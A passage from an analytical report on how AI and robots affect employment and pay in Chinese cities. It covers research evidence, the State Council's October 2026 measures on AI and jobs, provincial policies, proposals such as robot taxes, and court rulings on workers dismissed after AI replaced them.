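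The pay gains were clear only in the main AI centres, which include Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Chengdu and Chongqing. There, 1,000 more AI job adverts were associated with 0.42% higher pay. The estimate for other cities was five times as large, at 2.1%, but too imprecise to rule out zero. AI hiring could still affect pay in these smaller cities, which may have too few adverts for an effect to show. The gains were largest in the west, where Chengdu and Chongqing may account for much of the result, and close to zero in the centre and north-east.

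Fang and colleagues don't use an instrumental variable, so something else could have raised both AI hiring and pay. If a city opens a technology park, for example, AI firms may move in while construction and better transport raise wages for everyone. Using the previous year's adverts gave similar but less precise estimates, but this doesn't solve the problem because a city's boom usually lasts several years. The researchers describe their results as associations.

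The study also measures pay, not jobs. It leaves out anyone without a wage, so average pay could rise because low-paid workers lost their jobs. Controlling for schooling and age removes some of this distortion, but probably not all.

### Where firms develop AI and where they use it

An advert for an AI engineer usually means a firm is building or installing AI, but the jobs the software replaces may be in another city. For example, a software company in city A might hire 300 people to build a customer service chatbot, and banks in cities B and C might buy it and cut 200 clerks each.

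| City | Jobs before | Jobs after | AI adverts and patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 10,300 | Many |
| B | 10,000 | 9,800 | None |
| C | 10,000 | 9,800 | None |
| Total | 30,000 | 29,900 | |

The three cities together have lost 100 jobs. But employment rose by 3% in the city with AI adverts and fell by 2% in the other two, so comparing them would suggest that AI raised employment by 5%. Such comparisons are more misleading when a city sells more AI to other cities.

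The usual measures of AI in a city mostly have this weakness.

Patents record inventions. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi point out that firms with AI patents are often developers or suppliers, while an ordinary firm can subscribe to a language model without filing a patent. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) finds that universities and state-owned firms play a larger role in AI patenting in China than in the United States. A city with a strong technical university can therefore have many AI patents even if its offices use little AI.

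**Job adverts** are a closer measure of AI use, since firms also hire specialists to install AI. But they miss firms that buy a finished service and employees who use a chatbot on their own. They can also fall while use rises. In the data that Fang and colleagues collected, AI adverts peaked in 2018 and 2019 and had not recovered by 2024, while AI was spreading through ordinary workplaces. The researchers suggest that employers increasingly add AI to existing jobs instead of advertising separate AI posts.

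**The number of AI firms** mostly counts sellers of AI.

**National pilot zones** are cities that the central government has chosen to develop and test AI. *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Urban Resilience* (2026), which covers 283 cities from 2010 to 2023, found that the policy worked through innovation, new businesses and industrial upgrading. These are signs of a growing AI industry, but they do not measure how many offices use its products. The zones may also have received other support that affected jobs.

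**Government documents** can show how much attention officials pay to AI. Rodríguez-Pose and You counted AI-related words in the annual work reports of 270 cities, according to ITIF's *AI Robotics Adoption Boost Local Technological Innovation in Chinese Cities* (2024). A city's report can mention AI often even if few local firms use it.

Surveys measure AI use directly, but the results depend on who is surveyed. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi cite adoption rates of about 20% among firms in the national economic census, 25.5% among small businesses in early 2026, and, for generative AI, about 25% among listed companies at the end of 2025. In a 2025 survey of 3,112 workers by the recruitment site Zhaopin, 78.2% said they used AI at work every week. The census looks the most promising for city studies because it covers firms across the country and could in principle provide a rate for each city.

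Researchers could also adapt the formula for robot exposure by replacing industries with occupations. Zhang Dandan and colleagues have already used about 1.25 million job adverts from 2018 to 2024 to score Chinese occupations by how much of their work language models could do. Weighting those scores by each city's mix of occupations would estimate the city's exposure to AI, but not how much AI is actually used there. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi note that managers have high exposure scores but that data on the AI model Claude show relatively little use in management.

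### What city studies find about employment

The clearest finding of job growth comes from a 2026 paper in the journal *Systems*, which covers 268 cities from 2010 to 2023. It uses a measure of AI innovation, so it is also about developing AI rather than using it. A city with 1% more AI innovation had 0.044% more employment, according to *How Does AI Innovation Affect Urban Employment in China*, a summary by OwnYourAI, a company that offers AI services. At that rate, doubling AI innovation would raise employment by about 3%, or 31,000 jobs in a city with a million jobs. The gains were in industry and services, and mainly in southern cities.

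Growing cities attract universities, technology firms and workers at the same time, so the link could run from growth to AI innovation. A 1% rise in AI innovation is estimated to raise employment in neighbouring cities by 0.505%, more than 11 times the effect in the city itself. By that estimate, doubling AI innovation in the surrounding cities would raise a city's employment by 42%, which is not believable and suggests that the method picks up general regional growth.

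By contrast, Shen and Shi (2025), in *The Impact of City-Level AI Development on Individuals' Labor Force Participation*, matched cities' AI patents to the China Family Panel Studies and found that people in cities with more AI development were less likely to be in the labour force, and that those with jobs worked shorter hours. Older and low-skilled people were the most likely to drop out, while hours fell more for younger and high-skilled workers. Both effects were stronger in high-wage cities, where firms have more reason to replace people. Shorter hours are not necessarily bad, since Shen and Shi also found less overwork.

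Both findings can be true if newcomers take the new jobs, because a survey that follows families already living in the city mostly misses newcomers.

*城市智能化、居民劳动供给与包容性就业* (Li Chengming, Wang Xiao and Li Bo, 2023) uses the same survey but a different measure, the government's smart-city pilots of 2012 to 2014, and finds the opposite result, that the pilots raised labour force participation between 2010 and 2018. The pilots paid for a wide range of digital services and infrastructure, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of AI alone.

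Chen, Zhang and Own (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, studied employment quality in 195 prefecture-level cities from 2011 to 2019. They measured AI by robot exposure, calculated from each city's industries in 2008. Their quality index combines 11 indicators, including wages, pension and health insurance coverage, unemployment, GDP per head and the urban-rural income gap.

They found that more robots lowered the quality index slightly, with a coefficient of −0.0000355, and called the effect practically negligible. The coefficient looks tiny mostly because of the units. The robot measure averages 88 and reaches 4,848, with a standard deviation of 243. A one-standard-deviation increase in robots lowers the quality index by 0.0086, or about 0.12 of its standard deviation, which is modest but not negligible.

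The index is harder to defend because it includes GDP per head, GDP growth and the share of jobs in services, so a city's "employment quality" can rise without any change in anyone's job. The regional results are unclear, because the paper attributes its one positive estimate to eastern cities in some passages and to central and western cities in another. When Chen, Zhang and Own replaced robots with the number of AI companies, the effect became positive but statistically insignificant. They treat this as support for the main result, but it fits better with the view that the two measures capture different things.

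Guo and Feng (2026), in *人工智能时代的工资与劳动*, also present a study of robots as a study of AI. They found that robots lowered labour participation and labour's share of income but raised the wage rate. Both papers measure robots, as the earlier city studies did, so neither is evidence about chatbots or language models.

### Hiring since generative AI

The newest evidence comes from job adverts and compares occupations rather than cities. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses 752.6 million adverts that appeared on China's five leading recruitment platforms between January 2022 and June 2026. The researchers built a list of 44,479 tasks from these, and an AI model scored each one from 0 to 1 for how far a language model could take it over or speed it up. Greeting customers scored 0.20 and analysing data 0.75. An occupation's score is the weighted average of its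 tasks' scores.

Occupations with high scores have lost a good deal of their share of adverts. The slope of this relationship was −1.33 for occupations but −0.83 for broad categories of tasks, so tasks lost share more slowly than occupations did. For example, if employers post fewer adverts for customer service staff but ask sales staff to handle complaints, the customer service occupation shrinks more than the task of handling complaints. The mix of tasks within the remaining occupations hardly changed.

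Chen, Fang and colleagues stress that the pattern fits an ordinary slowdown as well as it fits AI. They also had to use shares of adverts instead of totals, because the number of adverts in their data grew from 30 million in 2022 to 287 million in 2025, partly through wider coverage of the platforms. The share of office jobs can therefore fall when delivery adverts multiply, even if employers advertise as many office jobs as before.

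Li Lixing and Wang Anqi describe several other Chinese studies of occupations, whose results depend heavily on the years they cover:

- **2015 to 2021:** Hu Lianyi and colleagues found that AI added about 1.14 million posts between 2016 and 2021, or 2.6% of new posts on the recruitment platform they studied. Gains from new tasks and from AI that helped workers outweighed displacement.
- **July 2022 to June 2023:** Zhang Yi and Jiang Shan analysed more than 5 million adverts for part-time online and offline work. After the release of ChatGPT, daily pay fell by about 19.9% in highly exposed work such as translation, writing and programming, mainly because firms wanted fewer people. This fits the Chengdu translator's account of falling pay.
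- **January 2021 to July 2025:** Yu Hang and colleagues examined about 1.62 million matches between jobs and applicants. After ChatGPT, applicants' education fitted the job better in exposed occupations than elsewhere, but employers also asked for more skills and higher qualifications.

The gain of 1.14 million posts predates ChatGPT, so we can't tell from it whether new tasks still outweigh displacement now that language models can write, translate and program. Li Lixing and Wang Anqi contrast the early Chinese gains with American research that found a relative fall of about 13% in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. Some of that contrast may come from the years studied rather than from differences between the two countries.

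Each advert that Chen, Fang and colleagues collected records its city. Researchers could use the 2022 adverts to measure how much of each city's hiring was in exposed occupations, and check whether total employment grew more slowly in the more exposed cities. They would need employment figures from another source, since adverts don't provide them.

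## The State Council's October 2026 measures on AI and employment

China's central government wants AI to spread quickly but also wants to limit the job losses it causes. On 23 October 2026 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published "opinions" on AI and employment, a type of document that gives policy direction to ministries and local governments. Opinions rank below laws and regulations, so a firm that ignores them breaks no law.

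### From adoption targets to job protection

The State Council set its targets for spreading AI in August 2025, before the October 2026 measures, in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), or AI Plus for short. It wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

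These percentages measure the spread of devices and agents, not the share of work that AI does. China could reach 70% because most people own an AI phone, without any firm changing its staffing, or miss the target even as a few large employers replaced thousands of clerks.

In January 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security announced that a document on AI and jobs was coming, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China to Unveil Policy to Address AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). On 18 June the State Council promulgated a five-year employment plan with nine key tasks, according to LexisNexis' *State Council Issues the Plan for Implementing the Employment-first Strategy* (2026).

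The minimum aim of that plan, the State Council's *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), is to avoid large-scale unemployment. Under the plan, officials should be cautious about policies that clearly shrink employment and weigh the number of jobs an investment project will bring. The plan has only a short clause on AI, mostly about using it to create jobs. The October opinions, document 29 of 2026, set out the rest of the AI policy.

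### Eighteen tasks, few of them binding

The full text is the State Council General Office's *关于适应人工智能技术发展助力构建就业友好型发展方式的意见* (2026). Its 18 tasks fall into six areas:

- **Creating jobs (tasks 1–4):** build AI industries, help small firms adopt AI cheaply, support start-ups and recognise new occupations. Eastern regions should host the core AI industry, while central and western ones take on work such as labelling data and making devices.
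- **Adopting AI with less harm to jobs (5–7):** have people and machines work together, slow displacement and assess employment risks.
- **Skills (8–9):** change university courses and train graduates, migrant workers and unemployed people in AI.
- **Employment services (10–12):** use AI to match people with jobs and benefits, and help displaced workers find new work.
- **Rights and social insurance (13–15):** protect workers who are managed by algorithms, extend insurance for flexible workers and share the gains through pay.
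- **Monitoring (16–18):** track job losses, study them and prepare for a large shock.

None of the tasks has a numerical target or a deadline. The table sorts the measures on displacement by how firmly the General Office words them.

| Measure | Wording | Who acts | New money or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first where labour is short or work is dangerous | Instruction | Not named | None |
| Caution in labour-intensive industries | Instruction | Not named | None |
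| Unemployment buffer period | Encouragement to explore | Firms | None |
| Employment risk assessment | Instruction for some projects, discretion for the rest | Project reviewers and "relevant departments" | None |
| Help for displaced workers | Instruction, under existing rules | Not named, in practice local employment offices | None |
| Unemployment benefits | Instruction to pay in full and on time | Unemployment insurance system | None |
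| Pensions for flexible workers | Encouragement | Workers | None |
| Injury cover for platform workers | Instruction to widen a pilot | Government and platforms | None |
| Monitoring and research | Instruction and study | Government departments and universities | None |

Most of the financial support in the measures is for job creation. AI firms that meet the conditions can join a special loan programme for employers that keep or add jobs, and state investment funds are to back AI companies. Displaced workers get support only under existing rules.

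### Where AI should go first, and where slowly

Task 6 calls for AI to spread first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill, where it is least likely to put anyone out of work. It also calls for care over the scope, intensity and pace of adoption in labour-intensive industries.

The two instructions conflict in industries that are both labour-intensive and short of workers, such as clothing. In the Beijing News' *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026), the general manager of a robotics company describes clothing factories that constantly need to replace people who retire or leave. He has a commercial interest in automation, but the earlier evidence on turnover in Chinese factories supports him. It is unclear from the opinions whether such a factory should automate first or slowly.

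A labour shortage also depends on pay. A factory that can't find sewing machinists at 5,000 yuan a month might find plenty at 7,000. Without a test for what counts as a shortage, almost any employer with vacancies could claim one.

In Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Wei Qijia, a researcher at the government's State Information Center, suggests regulating displacement that has no matching social benefit, a test the October measures do not include. Such displacement is close to what Acemoglu and Restrepo call so-so automation.

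### A warning before the job goes

In an unemployment buffer period, a firm warns workers and helps them move before large-scale use of AI affects them. The idea had never before appeared in a national policy document, according to the Economic Daily's *AI时代如何平衡创新和就业* (2026). The General Office only encourages firms to explore it, and sets no length or rate of pay.

Two workers described by the Beijing News show why the help matters more than the notice. In Guangdong, Ms Guo, who had studied Japanese, checked AI translations of subtitles for short dramas sold abroad. Her company then gave the whole job to AI, and she negotiated one month to look for work while still employed. Yuchen, a customer service worker at the online retailer JD.com with nearly ten years' experience, feared that a chatbot would replace him. He now trains the chatbot, because he can tell when its answers are wrong. A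 longer notice period would have given Ms Guo more time, but not a new job like the one JD.com had for Yuchen.

Waiting is also expensive for the firm. If software could do the work of 20 clerks who each earn 8,000 yuan a month, each month of delay would cost the firm 160,000 yuan in wages, and a three-month buffer would cost 480,000 yuan. A firm that isn't required to wait will probably pay that only if it expects something in return, such as a lower risk of losing a dismissal case.

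Retraining everyone to maintain the machines won't work either. In June 2026 JD.com announced a plan to send 700,000 frontline workers to more than 120 vocational schools to learn to maintain and repair robots. Zhang Ying (2026), in the legal commentary *人工智能就业风险审查*, reports that robot maintenance is expected to provide only about 10,000 jobs, or one for every 70 workers in the plan.

The buffer also does not help people who have not been hired yet, because they have no employer to give them notice. Bao Chunlei, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security, told the Beijing News that firms may respond to AI by freezing recruitment. The job adverts since 2022 are consistent with this, as beginners in exposed occupations have lost ground.

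### Benefits, refunds and flexible workers

The opinions do not change who can claim unemployment benefit. Claimants must have paid unemployment insurance for at least a year, have lost their job involuntarily, be registered as unemployed and be looking for work. The insurance fund also pays their health insurance premiums while they receive the benefit. Du Qinchun, the Chengdu translator, would probably not qualify, since he still has work.

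The insurance fund also pays employers to keep workers. Xinhua's *支持企业稳岗扩岗 政策“两延续一优化”* (2026) reports that four government departments extended these payments in summer 2026. Firms that dismissed few or no workers in the previous year can get back some of their unemployment insurance premiums, up to 30% for large firms and 60% for small and medium-sized ones. They can spend the refund on retraining, among other things. Firms can also receive up to 1,500 yuan for each person they hire who is a recent graduate or is registered as unemployed and aged 16 to 24.

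These sums are too small to change a decision about AI. Suppose a large firm pays 1,000 workers 100,000 yuan a year each, and its premiums come to 1% of pay. It would pay 1 million yuan in premiums and get back at most 300,000, the pay of three workers. If software could replace 50 workers, the firm would save 5 million yuan a year by dismissing them. The condition is even looser for the smallest firms, since one with 30 insured workers can dismiss six and still qualify.

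The General Office encourages flexible workers to join the urban employees' pension scheme and wants more people covered by a pilot scheme for injuries at work. Jiangsu province joined the pilot in 2022. By the end of October 2026 it had enrolled 4.92 million people through 23 platforms in ride-hailing, instant delivery and local freight, according to Xinhua Daily's *江苏多维度筑牢新就业形态劳动者权益保障体系* (2026). The count is cumulative, which is why it exceeds the province's 3.88 million platform workers. Jiangsu has also dropped the hukou requirement for flexible workers who want to pay into a pension there, which removes one barrier for migrants.

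Both schemes are useful, but neither replaces lost earnings. A courier can claim from the injury scheme for a leg broken on a delivery, but not for orders lost to a delivery robot.

### Driverless taxis go through the risk assessment

The employment risk assessment, a review of how many jobs an AI project may remove, is the measure most likely to affect what firms do. The central government has asked for job assessments of major projects since 2024. Task 7 extends them to AI projects in "market access" fields that could cause a "relatively large" employment shock, and reviewers must carry them out during project review. In other fields, officials assess projects "in light of actual conditions". The Beijing News stresses that the assessment is not a new approval step for every AI project.

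In a hypothetical city with 20,000 taxi and ride-hailing drivers, a company applies to run 500 driverless cars day and night, each doing the work of two drivers.

**Is it a market access project?** Probably, because carrying passengers for money needs a licence.

**Is the shock relatively large?** The cars would do the work of 1,000 drivers, or 5% of the total. The opinions set no threshold, so the city must decide whether 5% is relatively large. If the company instead applied five times for 100 cars each, each application would affect only 1% of drivers.

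**Which jobs count?** Suppose the company hires 100 local people to clean, charge and repair the cars, and lower fares attract enough new passengers that only 700 drivers lose their work. The project adds 100 jobs if reviewers count only its own staff. It removes a net 900 if they also subtract all the driving work that the cars take over, and 600 if they allow for the new trips. Only the last figure is close to net labour demand, and it depends on a forecast of how passengers will respond to cheaper fares.

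The opinions don't give a method for assessing a project's effect on jobs. Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang, had already assessed 13 major projects by the end of November 2025. Under its procedure, the developer submits its own assessment, the local human resources department checks it, and outside experts give an opinion if necessary. A robotaxi company that followed this procedure would make the first assessment of its own effect on jobs.

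If the risk is high, the relevant departments must arrange help for workers to change jobs. The opinions give reviewers no explicit power to refuse a project because of its effect on employment, though they do not rule it out. Tiantai postponed a platform for pooling small electricity sources partly because it would bring too few jobs, but stopping a project because it would destroy too many jobs would go further.

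The departments may have trouble identifying and reaching the drivers who need help. The drivers work for taxi firms, ride-hailing platforms or themselves. The robotaxi company has never employed them, so it has no affected employees to warn and no list of drivers to contact. Many ride-hailing drivers also have no unemployment insurance, and migrants may leave the city before anyone offers them training.

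Despite these gaps, the assessment would require an estimate of job losses before the cars arrive. Most office AI would not face even this requirement. An insurer that buys software to answer customers' questions, for example, usually needs no permission, so its project falls under the discretionary rule. The strictest part of the policy therefore applies to machines that need a licence, while the Chinese studies of language models find the clearest changes in clerical work, writing and translation.

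A city that reviews a project also has little reason to count the jobs that the software removes in other cities.

### Measuring the losses

Under tasks 16 to 18, departments are to share data on AI and employment, build early-warning models for regions and industries, and run a special survey of how far AI has spread, which jobs it creates or replaces, and how demand for skills is changing. The government will also support research centres on AI and employment.

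Researchers could learn more from the survey than from any other measure in the document. City studies still rely on proxies for AI use, such as patents. If the ministry published adoption and employment data for every prefecture, researchers could compare cities by how much they use AI as well as how much they develop it. However, the document does not commit the government to publishing anything.

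Firms' stated reasons for dismissals would be poor evidence of AI's role, because firms weaken their legal case by citing AI. Zhang Ying adds the example of a task that took ten people and now takes three. The job still exists, so each dismissal, taken alone, may not look like replacement by AI.

Jiangsu is adding data on industrial electricity use and wage payments to its monitoring, the Beijing News reports. Wage payments would show a shrinking payroll whatever reason the firm gave for the cuts. Electricity use is more helpful for factories than for offices, because an office with half as many clerks may use almost as much power as before.

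If AI causes large job losses, the government's existing arrangements for preventing mass unemployment apply, and officials should have response plans ready. The June plan allows places that can afford it to set up a reserve fund for employment risks. This optional fund is the closest either document comes to providing new money for a shock. Poor cities that depend on one industry may be the least able to pay for a fund, even though they may need it most.

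Shen Wei (2026), in *减缓AI替代冲击 释放就业发展新动能*, warns that new jobs may arrive later than the old ones are lost, in different places, and require different skills. He argues that useful monitoring must therefore cover regions, industries and groups of workers, as well as the pay and security of the new jobs. The national unemployment rate would not reveal a mismatch between lost and new jobs.

### What provinces and cities have done

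Jiangsu acted before the central government. Its 19 measures of September 2026 included an employment survey on AI and proposed exploring the buffer period. They also raised the idea of a minimum level of human participation in labour-intensive industries, but set no figure.

A staffing minimum could protect some jobs and eliminate others. Robots at the rice cooker factory replaced 30 welders in a workforce of 200. A rule that made the factory keep ten of them would raise its costs above those of a competitor in the next province. If it then lost 6% of its orders, about ten of the other 170 jobs would go, offsetting the ten the rule had saved. This risk matters in Jiangsu because the province exports a great deal. The rule would work better in services that customers must buy locally, such as restaurants.

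In November, Jiangsu's provincial government issued its own five-year employment plan, *江苏省“十五五”促进高质量充分就业规划* (2026). It makes job assessments part of the "social stability risk assessment" that Chinese governments already carry out before major decisions. This may give the assessments more force than the national text does, because officials take the risk of unrest seriously. The earlier finding that strikes over layoffs rose in provinces with more robots suggests that job losses and unrest should be assessed together. The plan also calls for officials to monitor large layoffs and keep in regular contact with important employers.

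Jiangsu has also set a target of 3 million subsidised training places between 2026 and 2030, a million of them in AI, according to Xinhua Daily's *江苏端出高质量就业“大礼包”* (2026). By late November 2026, the province had provided only about 6,500 subsidised places that year in occupations linked to platform work, or one for every 600 platform workers.

Other cities have experimented with course content. Shanghai offers a 40-hour certificate course for people who promote AI products. Shenzhen supports lead companies that can involve at least five other firms in training and, together with them, offer at least 300 jobs. Shenzhen's approach is more promising for displaced workers because the employers who shape the courses also have jobs to fill.

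The ministries came closest to detailed guidance in July, before the October measures, when the human resources ministry and three other bodies called for faster work on a system for assessing AI's effect on employment, according to the People's Daily Overseas Edition's *加快推进人工智能在人社领域应用发展* (2026). Most of their July document concerns the use of AI in the ministry's own services, with goals of about 20 applications in 2026 and 50 in 2027.

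### Will AI create enough jobs?

Officials argue that AI will restructure employment without eliminating it, if workers can adapt. Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry and information technology, made this argument in The Standard's *AI to drive employment restructure but not disappearance*, adding that earlier technological revolutions also raised fears about employment. The government can also point to growth in the industry. China recognised 72 new occupations in the past five years and another 11 in 2026, according to Xinhua's *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026), and AI-related adverts on the recruitment platform Maimai rose almost ninefold in a year.

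Those figures are weak evidence about total employment. A new official occupation may have a hundred workers or a million, and Xinhua gives the growth in adverts without the starting number. China has more than 6,200 AI companies. Even if they employed an average of 500 people each, they would provide 3.1 million jobs, or 0.4% of employment. Most of any gain in jobs would have to come from the productivity effect in the rest of the economy.

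Officials have a better argument in the number of people leaving the workforce. About 300 million people will retire in the next decade, according to Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs*, so machines could take over a lot of work without putting people out of it. But retirement opens up jobs faster in farming and factories than in the offices where graduates want to work.

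Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, thinks China can manage the change, partly because the state can influence its pace. He told the Beijing Daily, in *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击* (2026), that the opinions aim to prevent a large short-term shock. He also argues that AI's main strength is replacing people, unlike the internet's, which was connecting them. If the change is gradual, workers can move between industries and learn new skills. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's model of a race between automation and investment, the outcome depends on speed.

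Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is less confident. "Job destruction often precedes and outweighs job creation," he wrote in a recent book quoted by Gulf Times. He wants institutions to be ready before jobs are lost, and more support for services where lower prices would attract many more customers.

Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, told Gulf Times in March 2026 that spreading AI appeared to be a higher priority than preventing job losses. She thought the government was leaving itself room to respond later. The October opinions are such a response, but their first task includes the "in-depth" implementation of AI Plus. Local officials thus have percentages and dates for adoption, but only words such as "cautious" and "explore" for protecting jobs. An official choosing between a robotaxi company's investment and the drivers' jobs will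 find it easier to report the investment as a success.

That balance could shift if ministries define what counts as a large shock and attach penalties. Zhang Ying expects follow-up rules to make the assessment a practical compliance duty within one or two years, and advises firms to start recording how each AI project affects their staff. The first adoption target is due in 2027, so when those rules arrive, much of the AI they would cover may already be in use.

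## Other policy proposals and the evidence for them

Under the October 2026 measures, firms mostly decide how fast to adopt AI and what to do for the workers it replaces. Union officials, company founders and economists have proposed stronger steps, including taxes on automation, special unemployment insurance and a basic income. Chinese courts have already made some dismissals more expensive. These policies act on different parts of the task model, so a policy that suits a slow decline in factory jobs may help little if software replaces clerks within a few years.

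### Changing the pace or kind of automation

A tax on robots, or a limit on how many workers a firm can replace, weakens the displacement effect because fewer tasks move to machines. It also weakens the productivity effect, because those machines would have lowered costs. Workers as a group gain only if the displacement effect is larger, as with so-so automation, or if automation is outpacing the investment needed to raise wages.

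Chinese governments have mostly encouraged automation. Giuntella and colleagues note that Guangdong promised to spend $150 billion on industrial robots and new innovation centres for automation. Many cities also paid part of the price of robots.

A robot subsidy makes no difference to a firm that would have bought the robot anyway, but it can lead other firms to adopt so-so automation. If a 600,000-yuan robot saves only 500,000 yuan in wages over its life, a grant for a third of the price makes it profitable for the firm, but the worker loses the job and the robot costs the economy 100,000 yuan more than it saves.

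The best argument for subsidies is that early buyers help domestic robot makers improve. In *How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?*, Runhong Ma (2024) compared cities that introduced subsidies at different times. Robot patent applications rose by 13%, which supports the argument. But the entry of new manufacturing firms fell by 14%, while the turnover of larger industrial firms rose. Young firms create a large share of new jobs in most economies, so the fall in entry is a bad sign for employment, though hiring at the larger firms may have made up for it.

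Cities could slow so-so automation and save money by ending these subsidies. The main objection is that robots cushioned the export slowdown before 2016, as Ma and colleagues found. But their result barely changed when they left out the most heavily subsidised cities, so this effect doesn't seem to have depended on subsidies.

At the annual political meetings in Beijing in 2025, Lü Guoquan, chief of staff of the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, pointed to foreign practices that China could adopt, according to Stephen G. in *China on AI Job Loss*. They included a ban on replacing more than 30% of the workers in any one position, a rule that firms spend part of their savings on training, and an extra tax of 0.5 to 3% to pay for unemployment benefits.

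The cap would be easy to avoid. At the rice cooker factory, robots replaced 30 of the 40 welders, and the cap would have allowed only 12. But if the owner had first given welders, pressers and packers the same job title, the 30 replaced workers would have been just 15% of a group of 200.

The tax might be too small to matter, depending on what the percentage applies to. Suppose a firm saves 1.92 million yuan a year by replacing 20 clerks who each earned 8,000 yuan a month. A 3% levy on that saving would hardly affect the firm's decision to automate, and would raise 57,600 yuan a year, enough to pay two of the 20 clerks a benefit of 2,250 yuan a month.

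Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, argue for a temporary tax on robots. In their model of the American economy, older workers in routine jobs can no longer move to other occupations. Robots should be taxed while those workers are still in the labour force, and the best tax rate falls to zero once they have retired. China's middle-aged welders fit this description fairly well, since people over 45 did not take more training when robots arrived.

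### Robots and workplace accidents

A flat tax on robots would also slow their use in dangerous work, where they seem to have reduced serious accidents and deaths. Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Robots as Guardians*, compared Chinese cities using the usual measure of robot exposure. One more robot per thousand workers was associated with about 0.25 fewer serious accidents and 0.035 fewer deaths per thousand residents. They calculate that robots account for about two thirds of the fall in accidents between 2013 and 2019, and over 70% of the fall in deaths.

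Those shares are probably too high. There were only 0.218 serious accidents per thousand residents in 2013, so the estimate implies that one extra robot per thousand workers would eliminate more accidents than the average city had. In 2016, China also changed how it counts work accidents, which makes the national fall harder to interpret.

Evidence from outside the official statistics is more persuasive. Local officials have reasons to hide accidents, so Luo and colleagues also used a household health survey and data on Baidu searches about injury compensation. Both suggested that injuries fell. In the survey, injuries fell most among older and less educated people and in physically demanding factory jobs, and hardly at all among service workers. Nearly all of the improvement came from existing occupations becoming safer, and very little from job losses.

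Safety therefore improved most for older and less educated workers, but they also lost the most jobs. A government that taxed robots could exempt those that do hazardous work, which would fit the October instruction to use AI first where work is dangerous.

Officials can also slow automation by withholding permits. In mid-2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan petitioned the city to restrict Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that authorities then froze approvals for new vehicles and expansion to other cities for several months. An industry representative also told Scanlon that the delivery company Meituan had limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles because of government pressure to protect couriers.

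Cities can slow the automation of taxis with little risk of losing the work to competitors elsewhere, the usual objection to slowing automation, because taxis serve local passengers. Those passengers do have to wait longer for cheaper fares. But permits only help workers whose replacement needs a licence, and petitions work best for people who can gather in one place. Translators who work from home in different cities can't easily gather, and their replacement doesn't need a licence.

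### Court rulings on workers replaced by AI

Since December 2025, Chinese courts and officials have publicised at least four cases in which the company lost after dismissing an employee whose work was now done by AI or other software.

| City | Worker | What the company did | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Map data collector, hired in 2009 | Closed his department and switched to automated collection | 791,815 yuan |
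| Hangzhou | Quality supervisor, hired in 2022 | Offered him a post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000 | Over 260,000 yuan |
| Guangzhou | Graphic designer, over three years' service | Discussed only a payment, although it had new design posts | About 35,000 yuan, on top of 41,000 already paid |
| Yantai | Cashier, hired in 2015 | Judged the cashier unfit for other posts before discussing them | 78,000 yuan, on top of severance already paid |

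All four companies relied on Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law, which the Yantai news site Shuimu quotes in its report on the cashier. This provision lets an employer dismiss someone with 30 days' written notice, or an extra month's pay, if the objective circumstances behind the contract have changed significantly, the change has made the contract impossible to carry out, and the two sides have discussed a new contract without agreeing on one.

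A worker who leaves under this article receives severance of about one month's pay for each year of service. If the dismissal is unlawful, the employer owes double.

The Beijing arbitrators ruled that a significant change must be unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control. Typical examples are a natural disaster or a change in the law that forces a company to move or stop production, Beijing Daily reports. Adopting AI is a company's own decision, so the firm had passed an ordinary business risk on to the map data collector by dismissing him. Two courts then upheld the ruling, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

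Companies can't make up for skipping a legally required step in a dismissal by paying more. According to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), the Hangzhou firm offered its supervisor 311,695 yuan when it dismissed him, but the court held that the other post it had offered him was not a reasonable alternative because the pay cut was so large. In Yantai, the company's union had objected in writing that the company hadn't held the discussions the law requires.

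The law is less settled than these four results suggest. China Youth Daily reports that arbitrators in the Guangzhou case sided with the company before two courts sided with the designer. Chen Shiyuan, a judge in the case, told Workers' Daily that there is no blanket rule. In her view, it depends on whether technology has replaced a particular job in a particular industry to a degree that the employer could not resist, foresee or reasonably control. The work must also have disappeared permanently, with no prospect of keeping the person on through training or a transfer. The Guangzhou company failed that test because it still needed designers, but a company that no longer needed any might pass.

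The headline of Swezey (2026), *Chinese court rules firms can’t lay off workers on AI grounds*, goes further than the law, because an employer and a worker can still agree to end a contract. Article 41 also allows firms to make larger layoffs because of "major technological innovation" if they consult staff and report the plan to the labour authorities. Shen Jianfeng, a law professor at the Central University of Finance and Economics, told Workers' Daily that replacement by AI belongs under this article. The lawyer Yu Yue said that firms have rarely used it for AI, because the criteria are unclear and the procedure is strict and expensive.

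In the task model, the rulings work like a one-off tax on displacement. Suppose a clerk earns 8,000 yuan a month and has worked for a firm for five years. Lawful severance would cost the firm 40,000 yuan, and unlawful dismissal would cost 80,000. If software saves the firm 90% of the clerk's pay, the firm recovers the extra 40,000 in under six months. If it saves only 5%, recovery takes more than eight years. The penalty therefore deters so-so automation but has almost no effect on highly productive automation, which is roughly what the theory recommends.

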